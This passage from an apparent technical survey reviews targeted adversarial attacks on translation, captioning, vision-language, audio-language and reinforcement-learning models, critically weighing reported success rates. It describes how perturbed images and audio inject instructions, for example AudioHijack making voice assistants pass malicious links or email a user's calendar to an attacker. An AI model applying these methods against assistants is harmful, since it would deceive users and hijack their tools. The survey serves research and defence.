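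Many real attacks score close to this threshold. When Michel and colleagues let an untargeted attack substitute any word in French sentences, the altered sentences had a similarity of 0.73 to the originals and a transformer's English translations lost 0.25 of their quality, for a sum of 0.98. When they allowed only swapped letters within words, as in "Puorquoi" for "Pourquoi", the sum was 1.09. Their similarity measure counts shared runs of characters, which favours typos, but they chose it because it agreed best with human judgements. For keyword attacks, they suggested also requiring that the altered source not contain a translation of the keyword.

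Seq2Sick measures the distance between words with the translation model's own embeddings, in which neighbouring words need not mean similar things. To try to keep the sentence's meaning, *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues, 2023) instead uses embeddings from a language model, GPT-2, both to penalise changes and to choose the nearest real word. At each step, the attack also recomputes the position where the keyword is closest to being chosen.

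The attack was tested on transformer models that translate English into French and German. The keyword was either the word for "war" or the second, tenth or hundredth most likely word at some position in the translation. In every setting, the attack inserted the keyword in more than 75% of sentences. For "war", it succeeded 99% of the time in French and 84% in German, compared with 87% and 27% for Seq2Sick.

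They checked meaning with a program that rates how similar two sentences are. Its average ratings for the altered sentences ranged from 0.77 to 0.91, where 1 means identical, and the lowest was for "war" in German. These averages don't rule out that the attack simply added "war" or a related word to the English, because one new word in a 26-word sentence may barely affect the rating.

One of their examples does avoid the problem. The source says that no money from a "rescue package" should go to "additional bureaucracy", and the target keyword is "programme". Seq2Sick replaces "package" with "Programs", so the French is a correct translation of the altered sentence. The newer attack keeps "package" and changes "bureaucracy" to the misspelt "workforc". The French for "rescue package" changes from "plan de sauvetage" to "programme de sauvetage". This forces the keyword without putting it in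 the source, but the attacker gains little because "programme" is also an acceptable translation of "package".

In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024), Wu, Liu and colleagues measured how much the objection matters. They ran Seq2Sick with one keyword on a transformer that translates English news into Chinese, then used a bilingual dictionary to look for translations of the keyword in the altered English. In one example, the attack makes the Chinese word for "sleep" appear by adding "sleeping" to the source. Seq2Sick succeeded on 59% of sentences, but 44% of those successes were invalid because the altered English contained a translation of the keyword. That leaves a valid success rate of about 33%. The true rate may be lower, because a dictionary may not list a loose equivalent such as "detectives" for "police".

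They then proposed a stricter test. The attacker picks a word in the source and must change other words, keeping the sentence fluent, so that none of the chosen word's dictionary translations appears in the output. Their attack uses a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which replaces each word with probabilities over the whole vocabulary, adjusts them by gradient descent, and then draws real words from them. The attack succeeded in 73% of cases against the transformer, compared with 47% for an adapted Seq2Sick, and changed about 12% of the tokens. Human judges rated 34% of the altered sentences fully meaningful, 6% meaningless and the rest mediocre.

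The stricter test measures whether an attacker can remove a correct word, and any wrong word in its place counts as success, so it adds no evidence that an attacker can force a word of their choice. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) loosens the goal differently, requiring only that a classifier assign the translation to a chosen class. The evidence that an attacker can force a particular word while keeping the source's meaning is much weaker than the near-perfect success rates suggest.

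### Full captions from altered photographs

The objection is weaker when the input is an image. If people see a stop sign in both the original and the altered photograph, a caption about a teddy bear is wrong. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced an attack called Show-and-Fool that produced this error. Four of the five researchers later worked on Seq2Sick, which reuses the attack's keyword loss.

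The attack targeted Show-and-Tell, a captioning model. Its image network extracts features, and a recurrent network turns them into a sentence one word at a time. To force a full caption, the attacker adds up the gaps between the model's scores for the target word and its best competitor at every position, and feeds the model the earlier words of the target caption as context. When forcing only keywords, the attacker doesn't know the rest of the sentence, so the attack uses the model's current caption as context and updates it every five steps.

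The researchers attacked 1,000 photographs and required the caption to match the target exactly.

| Target | Success | Average size of perturbation (L2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full caption | 95.8% | 2.2 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.4 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.6 |

A perturbation of 2.2 changes a typical value by about half a brightness level out of 255, given pixel values between −1 and 1 and an image of 299 by 299 pixels, the usual size for this image network. One attack took about 38 seconds. In one keyword example, the model captioned a photograph of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

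Seq2Sick needed many more changes as the number of keywords grew, and its success rate on summaries fell below 50% with three keywords. In image captioning, forcing three keywords or a complete sentence was almost as easy as forcing one keyword. Cheng and colleagues attribute the robustness of text models to their discrete inputs and their enormous range of outputs. Captioning models also have a huge range of outputs, so the captioning results suggest that the discrete inputs matter far more.

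That range is smaller than it looks, because Chen and colleagues took each target caption from the model's own output for another photograph. They did so because a captioning model can only write sentences like those in its training data. The attack therefore controls which natural caption appears, whereas the attack on DeepSpeech could spell out unrelated text. This may also explain why three keywords needed a slightly larger perturbation than a full caption, since the model already produced the full captions, whereas the keywords required finding a sentence that fitted them. *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019) extends the method to partial captions, in which the attacker also fixes the positions of the chosen words.

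Chen and colleagues argue that captioning is inherently harder to attack than classification. As evidence, they attacked only the image network, and every time they got it to give a photograph the label they chose. When they gave the altered photographs to the captioning model, only 22% to 35% of the captions contained even a word related to the new label. This shows that controlling the label doesn't control the caption, but it is poor evidence that captions are harder to control, because the direct attack on captions succeeded 95.8% of the time with a smaller perturbation.

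The altered photographs also had some effect on a second captioning model. With a perturbation about ten times as large, its captions scored 0.245 for overlap with the target, where 1 is a perfect match. The two models' captions for the same unaltered photograph scored only 0.352 against each other, so ordinary disagreement between the models accounts for much of the gap from a perfect match. But both models used the same type of image network and the same training photographs, and Chen and colleagues counted similar captions as well as exact matches.

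### Making a decoder draw a different picture

A variational autoencoder is a generative model with an encoder, which compresses an image into a short vector called the latent representation, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that vector. In *Adversarial examples for generative models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) imagine two people who save bandwidth by sending each other only latent vectors. An attacker gives the sender a slightly perturbed picture of a kitten. The sender encodes it, and the receiver's decoder rebuilds a different picture, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account.

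The most effective attack overall aims at the latent vector. The attacker picks a target image x_t and searches for a perturbation that gives the original image nearly the same latent vector as the target, with E for the encoder:

minimise over δ: ‖E(x + δ) − E(x_t)‖ + λ‖δ‖

If the two vectors match, the decoder must produce the target, because the vector is its only input. A second attack compares the decoder's output with the target's reconstruction, which takes three to four times as long. A third trains a classifier on the latent vectors and attacks the classifier.

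On handwritten digits, the attack on the latent vector made the decoder draw a zero for nearly all the other digits, while random noise of the same size had no significant effect. The attack through the classifier fooled the classifier every time, but the decoder often drew something other than the target digit. Chen and colleagues found the same mismatch when they attacked labels to try to change captions.

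On photographs of house numbers, the attack on the latent vector turned about 85 of 100 reconstructions into convincing zeros, while the attack on the output did so for only about 5. On celebrity faces, both attacks made most reconstructions resemble the chosen face, but the attack on the output worked better. The researchers judged the face results by eye because faces have no natural classes.

These perturbations are larger than those for captions. On handwritten digits, they changed a typical pixel by about a tenth of the brightness range. The objection about changed sources also applies here. Of 12 altered house numbers that Kos and colleagues examined closely, 11 came out as zeros, but 2 of the altered inputs already looked like zeros to a person, and 2 more could be read as either digit. The attack needs an encoder that takes an image from the attacker, so these results don't extend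 to models that generate pictures from random noise alone.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model converts an image into tokens, places them alongside the tokens of a written question, and generates a text answer with an autoregressive decoder. An attacker can use the same loss as for an autoregressive speech recogniser and compute its gradient with respect to the image's pixels.

An image perturbation fitted to one question often fails when the user asks another. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the attention weights to find out why. When an attack carried over to a new question, the tokens of the reply continued to draw mostly on the image, whereas in failed attacks the question regained its influence. Similarly, when a prefix controls a speech recogniser, attention stays fixed on the attacker's part of the input.

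They therefore added a term to the loss for each target token and for a random 40% of the model's attention heads (the units that compute the weights):

attention loss = max( 0, 1.5 − A_image / A_text )²

A_image and A_text are the average attention weights on image tokens and on question tokens. The term is zero when the average image token receives at least 1.5 times as much attention as the average question token. Each pixel could change by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, and a reply counted as a success only if every character matched the target. One of the five targets was "Sorry, I cannot assist with it."

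| Model | Attack | Same question | Reworded question | Unrelated question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Target loss only | 69% | 52% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | With attention loss | 98% | 86% | 67% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Target loss only | 93% | 34% | 4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | With attention loss | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Target loss only | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | With attention loss | 88% | 79% | 66% |

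The full attack also includes several questions in the search and reduces its step size over time. When Wang and colleagues removed only the attention loss, success on unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 14% for one target on InternVL-2.5, so most of the improvement comes from that loss. Each image needs its own perturbation, which then works across questions. *GhostPrompt* (2026) instead uses Gumbel-softmax to find a text prompt that steers the model's output across many images.

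These are open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the attacker knew every parameter. The allowed change of 16 levels is also large compared with the half-level changes that controlled captions, and it may show in smooth areas of a picture.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows that an attacker with access to only the vision encoder can make a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. The attack matches the encoder's output to that of a target, much as Kos and colleagues matched latent vectors. An attacker could try the resulting picture on any system built on the same public encoder. This method controls what the model identifies in the picture, but not the exact wording of the description.

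Other researchers assume even less access. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) treats the victim model as a black box and distinguishes two goals, replacing the content of the whole image and changing the answer to one question while leaving unrelated content alone. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) considers an attacker who sees only the model's reply, and still counts a targeted attack as successful only if the reply exactly matches the chosen text.

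An attacker can also write an instruction into the picture. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), text embedded in a picture of a tiger tells the model not to describe it and to answer "Hello" instead. Larger models generally obeyed such text better, because they are better at following instructions. This attack exploits a different weakness from a perturbation, since the model reads the words correctly but wrongly treats them as a command.

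## Forcing chosen replies and actions from voice assistants

An attacker who controls a speech recogniser controls only its transcript, so the damage depends on what other software does with the text. For example, one voice assistant passed Whisper's transcript to a separate language model, and an inserted phrase made the assistant give the wrong capital for the United States. Newer assistants use an audio-language model, a single large language model that takes in sound directly and replies in text or speech.

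Some of these models can also call tools. The model writes a short structured text that names a tool, such as an email program, and gives its inputs. Ordinary software then reads this text and carries out the action. An attacker can target a tool call in the same way as any other chosen sentence, using the usual loss for an autoregressive decoder unchanged.

### How sound enters a language model

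A language model works on embeddings, so sound has to be converted into a sequence of vectors that the model can process alongside the embeddings of written words. Models do this in two main ways, both of which start with an encoder that turns each short stretch of sound into a feature vector.

In a discrete-token model, a tokeniser compares each feature vector with a fixed list of vectors, called a codebook, and keeps only the number of the nearest one. These numbers act as extra words in the language model's vocabulary. In a continuous-feature model, a small adapter network maps the feature vectors directly into the space of word embeddings, which preserves more acoustic detail than a codebook does. A few models use both.

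The difference matters to an attacker because gradients pass through an adapter but not through a tokeniser. Suppose a feature vector is 0.3 from code 17 and 0.4 from code 52. The tokeniser outputs the nearest code, 17, and still does so if a small perturbation changes the distances to 0.34 and 0.36. The gradient is therefore zero, even though the perturbation has brought the output close to changing.

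### An attacker who controls only the recording

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, present an attack called AudioHijack. (This is Meng Chen's team, not the one that attacked captioning models.) They assume that a user gives an assistant a recording the attacker has already altered, along with an instruction such as to transcribe a meeting or identify a song. The attacker might have posted the recording online or might be speaking in the meeting. The attacker can't see or change the user's instruction, which may be typed or spoken.

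This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which material that the model should only analyse makes it do something the user never asked for. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had demonstrated this with sound on two models in 2023, but people could easily hear the perturbations.

The attacker has white-box access to the model. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic because many companies publish the parameters of their audio-language models, or of models closely related to the ones they sell.

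AudioHijack forces an audio-language model to include a chosen passage in its reply. Once the model has output a sentence announcing a web search, it is likely to carry out the search. Mixing a spoken command into the recording would be simpler, but the user could hear it, and some audio-language models don't follow spoken instructions.

### How AudioHijack works

The attack uses Gumbel-softmax to get gradients through the tokeniser, a technique that also helps attackers choose words in translation attacks. The model still receives the nearest code when it processes the sound, but the gradient is calculated as if the tokeniser had returned a weighted mixture of codes, with more weight on nearer ones. In a two-code version of the example above, distances of 0.3 and 0.4 could give weights of about 52% and 48%. Moving the feature vector towards code 52 raises that code's weight smoothly, so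 the attacker can tell which way to move the vector. Carlini and Wagner's method for MP3 compression, which calculates gradients as if compression changed nothing, doesn't work here because the feature vectors and the language model's embeddings have different lengths.

The second part makes the perturbation work for instructions the attacker has never seen. AudioHijack does this with expectation over transformation, averaging the loss over many user instructions instead of many rooms. It also adds a penalty when attention from the reply's tokens to the recording is too low. As in the attention-hijacking attack on vision-language models, the penalty is meant to keep attention from shifting back to the user's instruction.

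The third part disguises the change as an echo. Instead of adding noise, the attack convolves each short stretch of the recording with its own artificial room response. These responses start out as a copy of one measured in a real room, and gradient descent then adjusts them. Together, the parts give

minimise: average over instructions of loss(reply, t) + α · (distance from the naturally echoing recording) + β · (shortfall in attention)

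where t is the target reply and α and β set the weights of the two penalties.

Chen and colleagues tested the second part on Voxtral-Mini, a small model from Mistral AI. Perturbations fitted to one typed and one spoken instruction produced the intended behaviour on 18% to 65% of new instructions, while those fitted to many did so on more than 77% in every test. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points when the search used one context and 1 to 14 when it used many. Most of the perturbations' ability to work on new instructions therefore comes from averaging over many contexts.

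### Judging an open-ended reply

An attack on a speech recogniser can be scored by checking whether the transcript matches the target. A voice assistant, however, can refuse a request or recommend a dangerous link in many different wordings, and its reply can contain the attacker's exact words without doing what the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues therefore report both the share of replies that contain the exact target text and the share that show the intended behaviour.

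To measure behaviour in ordinary replies, they gave three commercial language models a description of the behaviour and asked whether each reply clearly and predominantly showed it. Averaging the three sets of verdicts reduced the effect of one model's quirks, but not of mistakes that all three share. The verdicts also don't show whether the attack caused the behaviour. An assistant may refuse a request or misunderstand a recording without any attack, so a comparison with unaltered audio matters more when the target is a loosely defined behaviour than when it is an exact string.

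Tool calls allow a firmer test, because software can check whether the call ran. The behaviour rate is the product of three shares: how often the model called a tool, how often the call had valid syntax, and how often a valid call ran with the right name and details. One test on Voxtral-Mini tried to make the model list the user's calendar events and then email them to the attacker. The shares were 63%, 97% and 96%, giving a behaviour rate of 59%. The exact target text appeared in 89% of replies, but the model often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email.

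A model can also take the intended action more often than it writes the exact text. When the target was a web search announced in ordinary words, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal wrote the exact text 89% of the time but made the intended search 91% of the time, so an exact-match test would have counted some successful attacks as failures.

### Results on thirteen models

The 13 open models comprised three with discrete tokens, nine with continuous features and one, Kimi-Audio, with both. Chen and colleagues tried to force six kinds of misbehaviour:

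- claiming to be unable to hear the recording
- refusing the user's request
- stating a falsehood, for example that scientists have proved the Earth is flat
- passing on a malicious link
- adopting a persona, such as a pirate's
- misusing a tool

The researchers altered 15-second recordings, using 100 instructions in the search and 100 different ones in the test. They tested the first five kinds of misbehaviour on all 13 models, in 13,000 trials. Averaged over the models, each kind appeared in 84% to 94% of replies. Only three of the models could call tools. On those three, the attack's average success ranged from 79% for the calendar-and-email sequence to 96% for a web search, so both ends of the paper's headline range come from tests on three models.

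SpeechGPT, a discrete-token model, was the main exception, with success rates of 15% to 42%. Its codebook has only 1,000 entries, while the other two discrete-token models have more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues suggest that the small codebook leaves the attacker fewer ways to adjust the sound. This is plausible, since a small change is less likely to move a feature vector from one code to another when the codes are far apart. But the models differ in other ways too. Llama-Omni and VITA-Audio sometimes stated the falsehood and then corrected it, so the attack failed even though the attacker's text appeared.

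Success depended more on the length of the recording than on the length of the user's instruction, although it fell slightly for spoken instructions of more than 100 tokens. On Gemma-3n, the smallest model, altering 15 seconds of a one-minute recording made the model claim it could hear nothing in 97% of cases. In a ten-minute recording, altering 15 seconds worked in only 58% of cases, and altering 30 seconds worked in 89%. A short perturbation has less effect in a long recording because the model's attention is also spread over the rest of the audio, in addition to the user's instruction.

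Unlike most recognisers, an assistant usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same input can give different replies. This also makes a chosen reply harder to force. When the researchers raised Voxtral-Mini's temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, above its default of 0.7, tool misuse declined fastest, since one wrong character can make a tool call invalid. The other kinds of misbehaviour still succeeded more than 60% of the time at a temperature of 1.3.

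### Can people hear the change?

For speech recordings, AudioHijack's perturbation had about 0.12% of the signal's power, compared with 0.6% for a conventional attack that added noise and kept it small. On an automatic measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, AudioHijack scored 3.16 and the conventional attack scored 2.23.

These figures understate how much AudioHijack changes a recording, because Chen and colleagues compared its output with a version that already had a natural echo. They chose this reference to make the comparison fair, but someone who knows the original, or who expects a clean studio recording, might notice the echo.

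The study did not test the audio on human listeners. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* describes the altered audio as completely undetectable to the human ear, but the measurements support only a weaker claim, that the recording sounds much like one with an ordinary echo.

### Commercial assistants with public relatives

Chen and colleagues then sent altered recordings to three commercial models through their providers' APIs: Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, hosted on Azure, and Mistral's Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small. They had no access to the hosted models' parameters. For Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, they had computed the perturbations on close counterparts with public weights. For Voxtral Small, they used perturbations made for the public Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a much smaller language model.

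| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims it can't hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers chose 50 trials that had already succeeded on the local model. The table therefore shows how often a working attack carried over, and an attacker who doesn't first select successful attacks should expect lower rates.

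On Voxtral Small, attacks succeeded least often when the target was the malicious link and most often when it was a refusal. The model must reproduce every character of the link, much as an attack transferred between recognisers must produce the exact chosen sentence, whereas a refusal counts in any wording. Success rates for open-ended replies depend heavily on how much variation the definition of success allows.

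The researchers reported the weaknesses to Microsoft and Mistral. According to Futurism, Mistral did not answer a request for comment from the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Microsoft replied that the study tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself" and that developers can add further protection around it. This objection is partly fair, because the researchers defined the tools themselves and did not test finished products or devices, where a required confirmation might stop an email. But an attacker can force a model to state a falsehood or give a malicious link without using any tool, so a confirmation step would not prevent either.

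### Attacking only the encoder

The results on Voxtral Small raise the possibility that an attacker needs to know only the encoder, which many systems share. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) tested a universal perturbation of this kind on Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, a continuous-feature model with a Whisper encoder. The attacker needs the encoder's parameters but no access to the language model.

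They first synthesised a spoken version of the target phrase and ran it through the encoder, E. They then searched for one perturbation that makes any recording produce nearly the same features:

loss = average over frames i of [ 1 − cos( E(x + δ)ᵢ , E(target speech)ᵢ ) ]

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the loss is zero when every frame matches. All sound reaches the language model through the encoder, so if the features match the target's closely enough, the model should respond as if someone had spoken the phrase. The attack on latent vectors in image autoencoders relied on the same principle. Chen and colleagues had rejected feature matching for AudioHijack because features from sound and embeddings from text are too different. Ziv and colleagues avoid that problem by matching the features of one sound to those of another.

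They computed a separate perturbation for each of three phrases and tested it on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections that they had not used in the search.

| Test recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone-style speech | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| Audiobooks | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| One-second commands | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
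| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise with the same amplitude limit never produced a target. The only figure reported for distortion is that limit, 0.02 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. How large the perturbation is relative to the speech depends on the recording. If the speech peaks at 0.2, the perturbation can reach 10% of that peak. Ziv and colleagues call the distortion minimal but report no listening test.

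Ziv and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's transcription matched the target exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing and allowing alternative spellings of "Qwen". This test, of the kind used for speech recognisers, shows that an attacker can replace the words the model extracts from the sound. It doesn't show that an assistant would act on those words, for example by unlocking a door, particularly if the user had asked only for a summary. AudioHijack's tool tests measured the action itself. Ziv and colleagues tested only one language model, so it is still a prediction that one perturbation could work on many products with the same encoder.

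### Playing the attack through a loudspeaker

All of AudioHijack's reported tests passed the sound to the models digitally. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, had already tried playing sounds aloud, with white-box access to Qwen2-Audio. They looked for two- or four-second noises that make the model write "Hey Qwen", alone or followed by a command to delete calendar events or send money. The noises worked every time when given to the model as digital files.

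A noise optimised without any distortions never worked when played from a laptop's loudspeaker to a phone. Shifting it in time and adding random noise during the search made no difference. Combining time shifts with blanking out random frequency bands raised success to 70%, and adding random noise as well raised it to 100%. The model still wrote "Hey Qwen" every time when a system prompt told it to ignore background noise.

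The conditions were easier than AudioHijack's because the model received only the attacker's noise, with no recording to preserve and no competing user instruction. Each rate comes from ten replies generated with different random seeds, which measures the model's randomness but gives little information about other rooms or devices. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the setup left out real wake-word detectors and the password checks that might protect a payment. The model wrote the command to send money, but no software was connected to carry it out.

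## Luring a reinforcement-learning agent into a chosen state

A reinforcement-learning agent receives a new observation after every action, whereas a voice assistant usually receives one recording and gives one reply. An attacker can therefore alter many of the agent's inputs in a row and see the effect of each before choosing the next. The first attacks on trained agents used this access only to lower the agents' scores, but luring an agent into a particular state also requires a plan.

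### Lowering an agent's score

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the fast gradient sign method to agents that play Atari games. The agent receives the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and outputs a probability for each action. The method needs a correct label, which a game screen lacks, so the researchers assumed that a trained agent plays well and used its most probable action as the label. They then perturbed the input to make this action less probable.

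They did this to every frame in four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders), with agents from three training algorithms. Two of these, A3C and TRPO, train the action probabilities directly. The third trains a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates each action's total future reward, called its Q-value, and takes the action with the highest Q-value. A DQN's choice stays the same under most tiny changes to the screen, so the gradient of that choice is almost always zero. To get a usable gradient, the researchers converted the Q-values into probabilities.

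In many cases, a perturbation of 0.001 per pixel cut the agent's return by half or more. One brightness level in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so a change this small is lost to rounding when the image is saved. The attacker has to alter the numbers after that rounding, just before they reach the network. The result shows how sensitive these policies are, but an attacker who can only change the scene in front of a camera would need a larger perturbation.

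Concentrating the change on a few pixels did even more damage. The four screens contain 28,224 values, so an average change of 0.001 per value is enough to turn 28 of them from black to white. In one Pong example, the attack used this allowance to draw a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations on one agent and used them on another that had learned the same game. These lowered the score less than white-box perturbations did, especially when the two agents were trained with different algorithms, but the drop was still significant in most games. As with image classifiers, the attack that transferred was untargeted, because any bad action counted as success.

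### Choosing when to attack

Perturbing every frame gives a defender many chances to notice, and perturbations at unimportant moments achieve nothing, as in the earlier Pong example.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, measured how much the timing of an attack matters for an A3C agent playing Pong. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 frames a game, was not very effective. They then perturbed frames only when the agent's value function, its estimate of future reward, was above a threshold, which meant the agent was probably about to score. This did far more harm than perturbing every tenth frame, with about 120 frames perturbed a game. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between had the same effect as computing one for every frame.

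Lin and colleagues based their strategically-timed attack on the agent's action probabilities instead. An episode of L steps has 2^L possible sets of steps to attack, far too many to compare, so they used a simple rule. For each state s, they computed the gap between the most and least probable actions:

c(s) = max over a of π(s, a) − min over a of π(s, a)

The attacker perturbs the observation only when c(s), the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action probabilities, reaches a threshold, β. If a Pong agent gives "up" a probability of 0.90, "stay" 0.08 and "down" 0.02, the gap is 0.88, which suggests that the choice matters. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the gap is only 0.03, and the attacker waits. For a DQN, the attacker first converts the Q-values into probabilities. The attacker uses the Carlini-Wagner method to make the agent take the action it rated lowest.

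Across five Atari games, this attack lowered the agents' rewards as much as attacking every step did, while perturbing about 25% of the steps on average. The researchers tried several values of the threshold β and reported the lowest attack rate that matched the every-step attack. An attacker who has to fix β in advance might need more perturbations or do less harm.

A later comparison mostly supports the result. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both attacks on Breakout, which was not among the original five games. Without an attack, four agents scored between 356 and 427 points. The fast gradient method, applied at every step, reduced their scores to between 34 and 41. The strategically-timed attack did almost as much damage, reducing them to between 44 and 58.

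Untargeted attacks have since become stronger. An attack by He and colleagues cut the same Breakout scores to between 6 and 8 by taking earlier perturbations into account. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the Pong score of DreamerV3, an agent with an internal memory of earlier frames, from 21 to 3, though with a much larger perturbation budget of 24/255.

### How the enchanting attack works

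In the enchanting attack, the attacker picks a target state, s_g, and a number of steps, H, and tries to get the agent into that state H steps later. Lin and colleagues, who proposed the attack, suggest that an attacker could, for example, make a self-driving car hit a chosen obstacle.

The attack has two steps. The first is to find a sequence of actions that would lead to the target state if the attacker controlled the agent's actions directly. The second is to find perturbations that make the agent take those actions.

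For the planning, the attacker uses a neural network that predicts video frames. Given the current screen and a list of future actions, it predicts what the screen will show afterwards:

predicted screen = M(s_t, a_t, a_{t+1}, …)

The model learns how the game responds to actions and needs no information from the agent under attack. The attacker can use it to test a plan without playing the real game, and can score the plan by the Euclidean distance between the predicted and target screens.

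There are far too many possible plans to try them all, so Lin and colleagues search with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples plans and learns from the best ones:

1. Give every action some probability at each step of the plan.
2. Draw 2,000 action sequences from these probabilities.
3. Run each sequence through the video model and measure how far its final screen is from the target.
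4. Keep the 400 closest sequences and reset the probabilities to match them.
5. Repeat from step 2, then choose the sequence that ends closest to the target.

For example, suppose three actions are possible at each step, each with a starting probability of one third. If 240 of the best 400 sequences begin with "up", the probability of "up" at the first step rises to 240/400, or 0.6. More of the next 2,000 samples will then begin with "up", which focuses the search on promising plans. The paper also lists a setting of 5 without explaining it. This is probably the number of rounds.

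To make the agent take the planned first action, the attacker treats the agent as a classifier and runs an ordinary targeted attack, with that action as the target label. Lin and colleagues again use the Carlini-Wagner method, and stop the search once the largest change to any pixel is below 0.007, a little under two brightness levels out of 255. The agent sees the altered screen and acts, and the game moves to its next state.

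After the agent takes the plan's first action, the attacker runs the search again from the state the game has actually reached, rather than moving on to the plan's second action. They then perturb the next observation to force the first action of the new plan, and repeat this until the H steps are over.

### Why the attacker plans again at every step

A fixed plan is fragile because every perturbation has to work. If each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all H succeed is p^H. This falls quickly even when p is high:

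| Success per step | All 10 steps succeed | All 40 steps succeed | All 120 steps succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 30% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.2% |

An attacker who replans doesn't need the agent to make every planned move. Suppose the target requires the paddle to be ten moves higher in 40 steps. If the agent moves the wrong way at step 3, the new plan adds upward moves later to make up for it. The attack fails only if the wrong moves use up the spare steps or cause something that can't be undone, such as losing a life.

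Planning again also limits the video model's errors. A prediction 40 steps ahead can drift far from the real game because each small error affects later frames. But at step 30, the attacker has a real screen to start from and needs to predict only ten more steps.

The attack takes a great deal of computation. If the search uses five rounds of 2,000 sequences, it tests 10,000 plans at every step. Over a 40-step attack, with the plan getting one step shorter each time, the video model has to predict about 8 million frames. An attacker can pause a game emulator during the search but can't pause a moving car. Lin and colleagues report no timings, so their experiment doesn't show that the attack could run in real time.

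Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, built a version of the attack for five simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Their planner also starts afresh at every step, which they say strengthens the attack by avoiding errors from the gap between the planned and actual paths. A robot's action is a list of numbers instead of a choice from a menu, so the attacker looks for the perturbed observation that brings the policy's output as close as possible to the planned action:

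minimise over δ: ‖π(x + δ) − a_planned‖, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Under this attack, the ten policies tested kept between about 3% and 45% of their normal reward. For four of them, it was the most damaging of four attacks. The planner looked for actions that would make the robot perform badly, for example by falling over, and the researchers measured lost reward. The experiment confirms that an attacker can combine planning with perturbations on a different kind of agent, but it doesn't test whether the robot ends up in a state chosen in advance.

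An attacker may also be able to use a simpler model than a video predictor. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a model that predicts only the next observation and learns from recorded demonstrations, without querying the victim. The attack uses these predictions to push a robot towards violating limits on its state. This target is broader than a single state because any violation counts as success.

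### Results in five games

Lin and colleagues tested the enchanting attack on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and ChopperCommand, with one DQN agent and one A3C agent for each game. They let the agent play to one of ten points spread evenly through a typical game and saved the state. They then played H random actions, using nine values of H between 1 and 120, and recorded the resulting screen as the target. They restored the saved game, let the agent play under attack for H steps, and compared the final screen with the target.

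For horizons of fewer than 40 steps, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. Forty steps take less than three seconds of play if the agent acts on every fourth frame, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The attack worked less well in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where several enemies appear or move at random. The researchers say this made the video model less accurate.

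The paper's abstract gives a success rate of more than 70% but omits two qualifications that appear in the conclusion: the limit on the horizon and the two games where the attack did worse.

### How much the success rate proves

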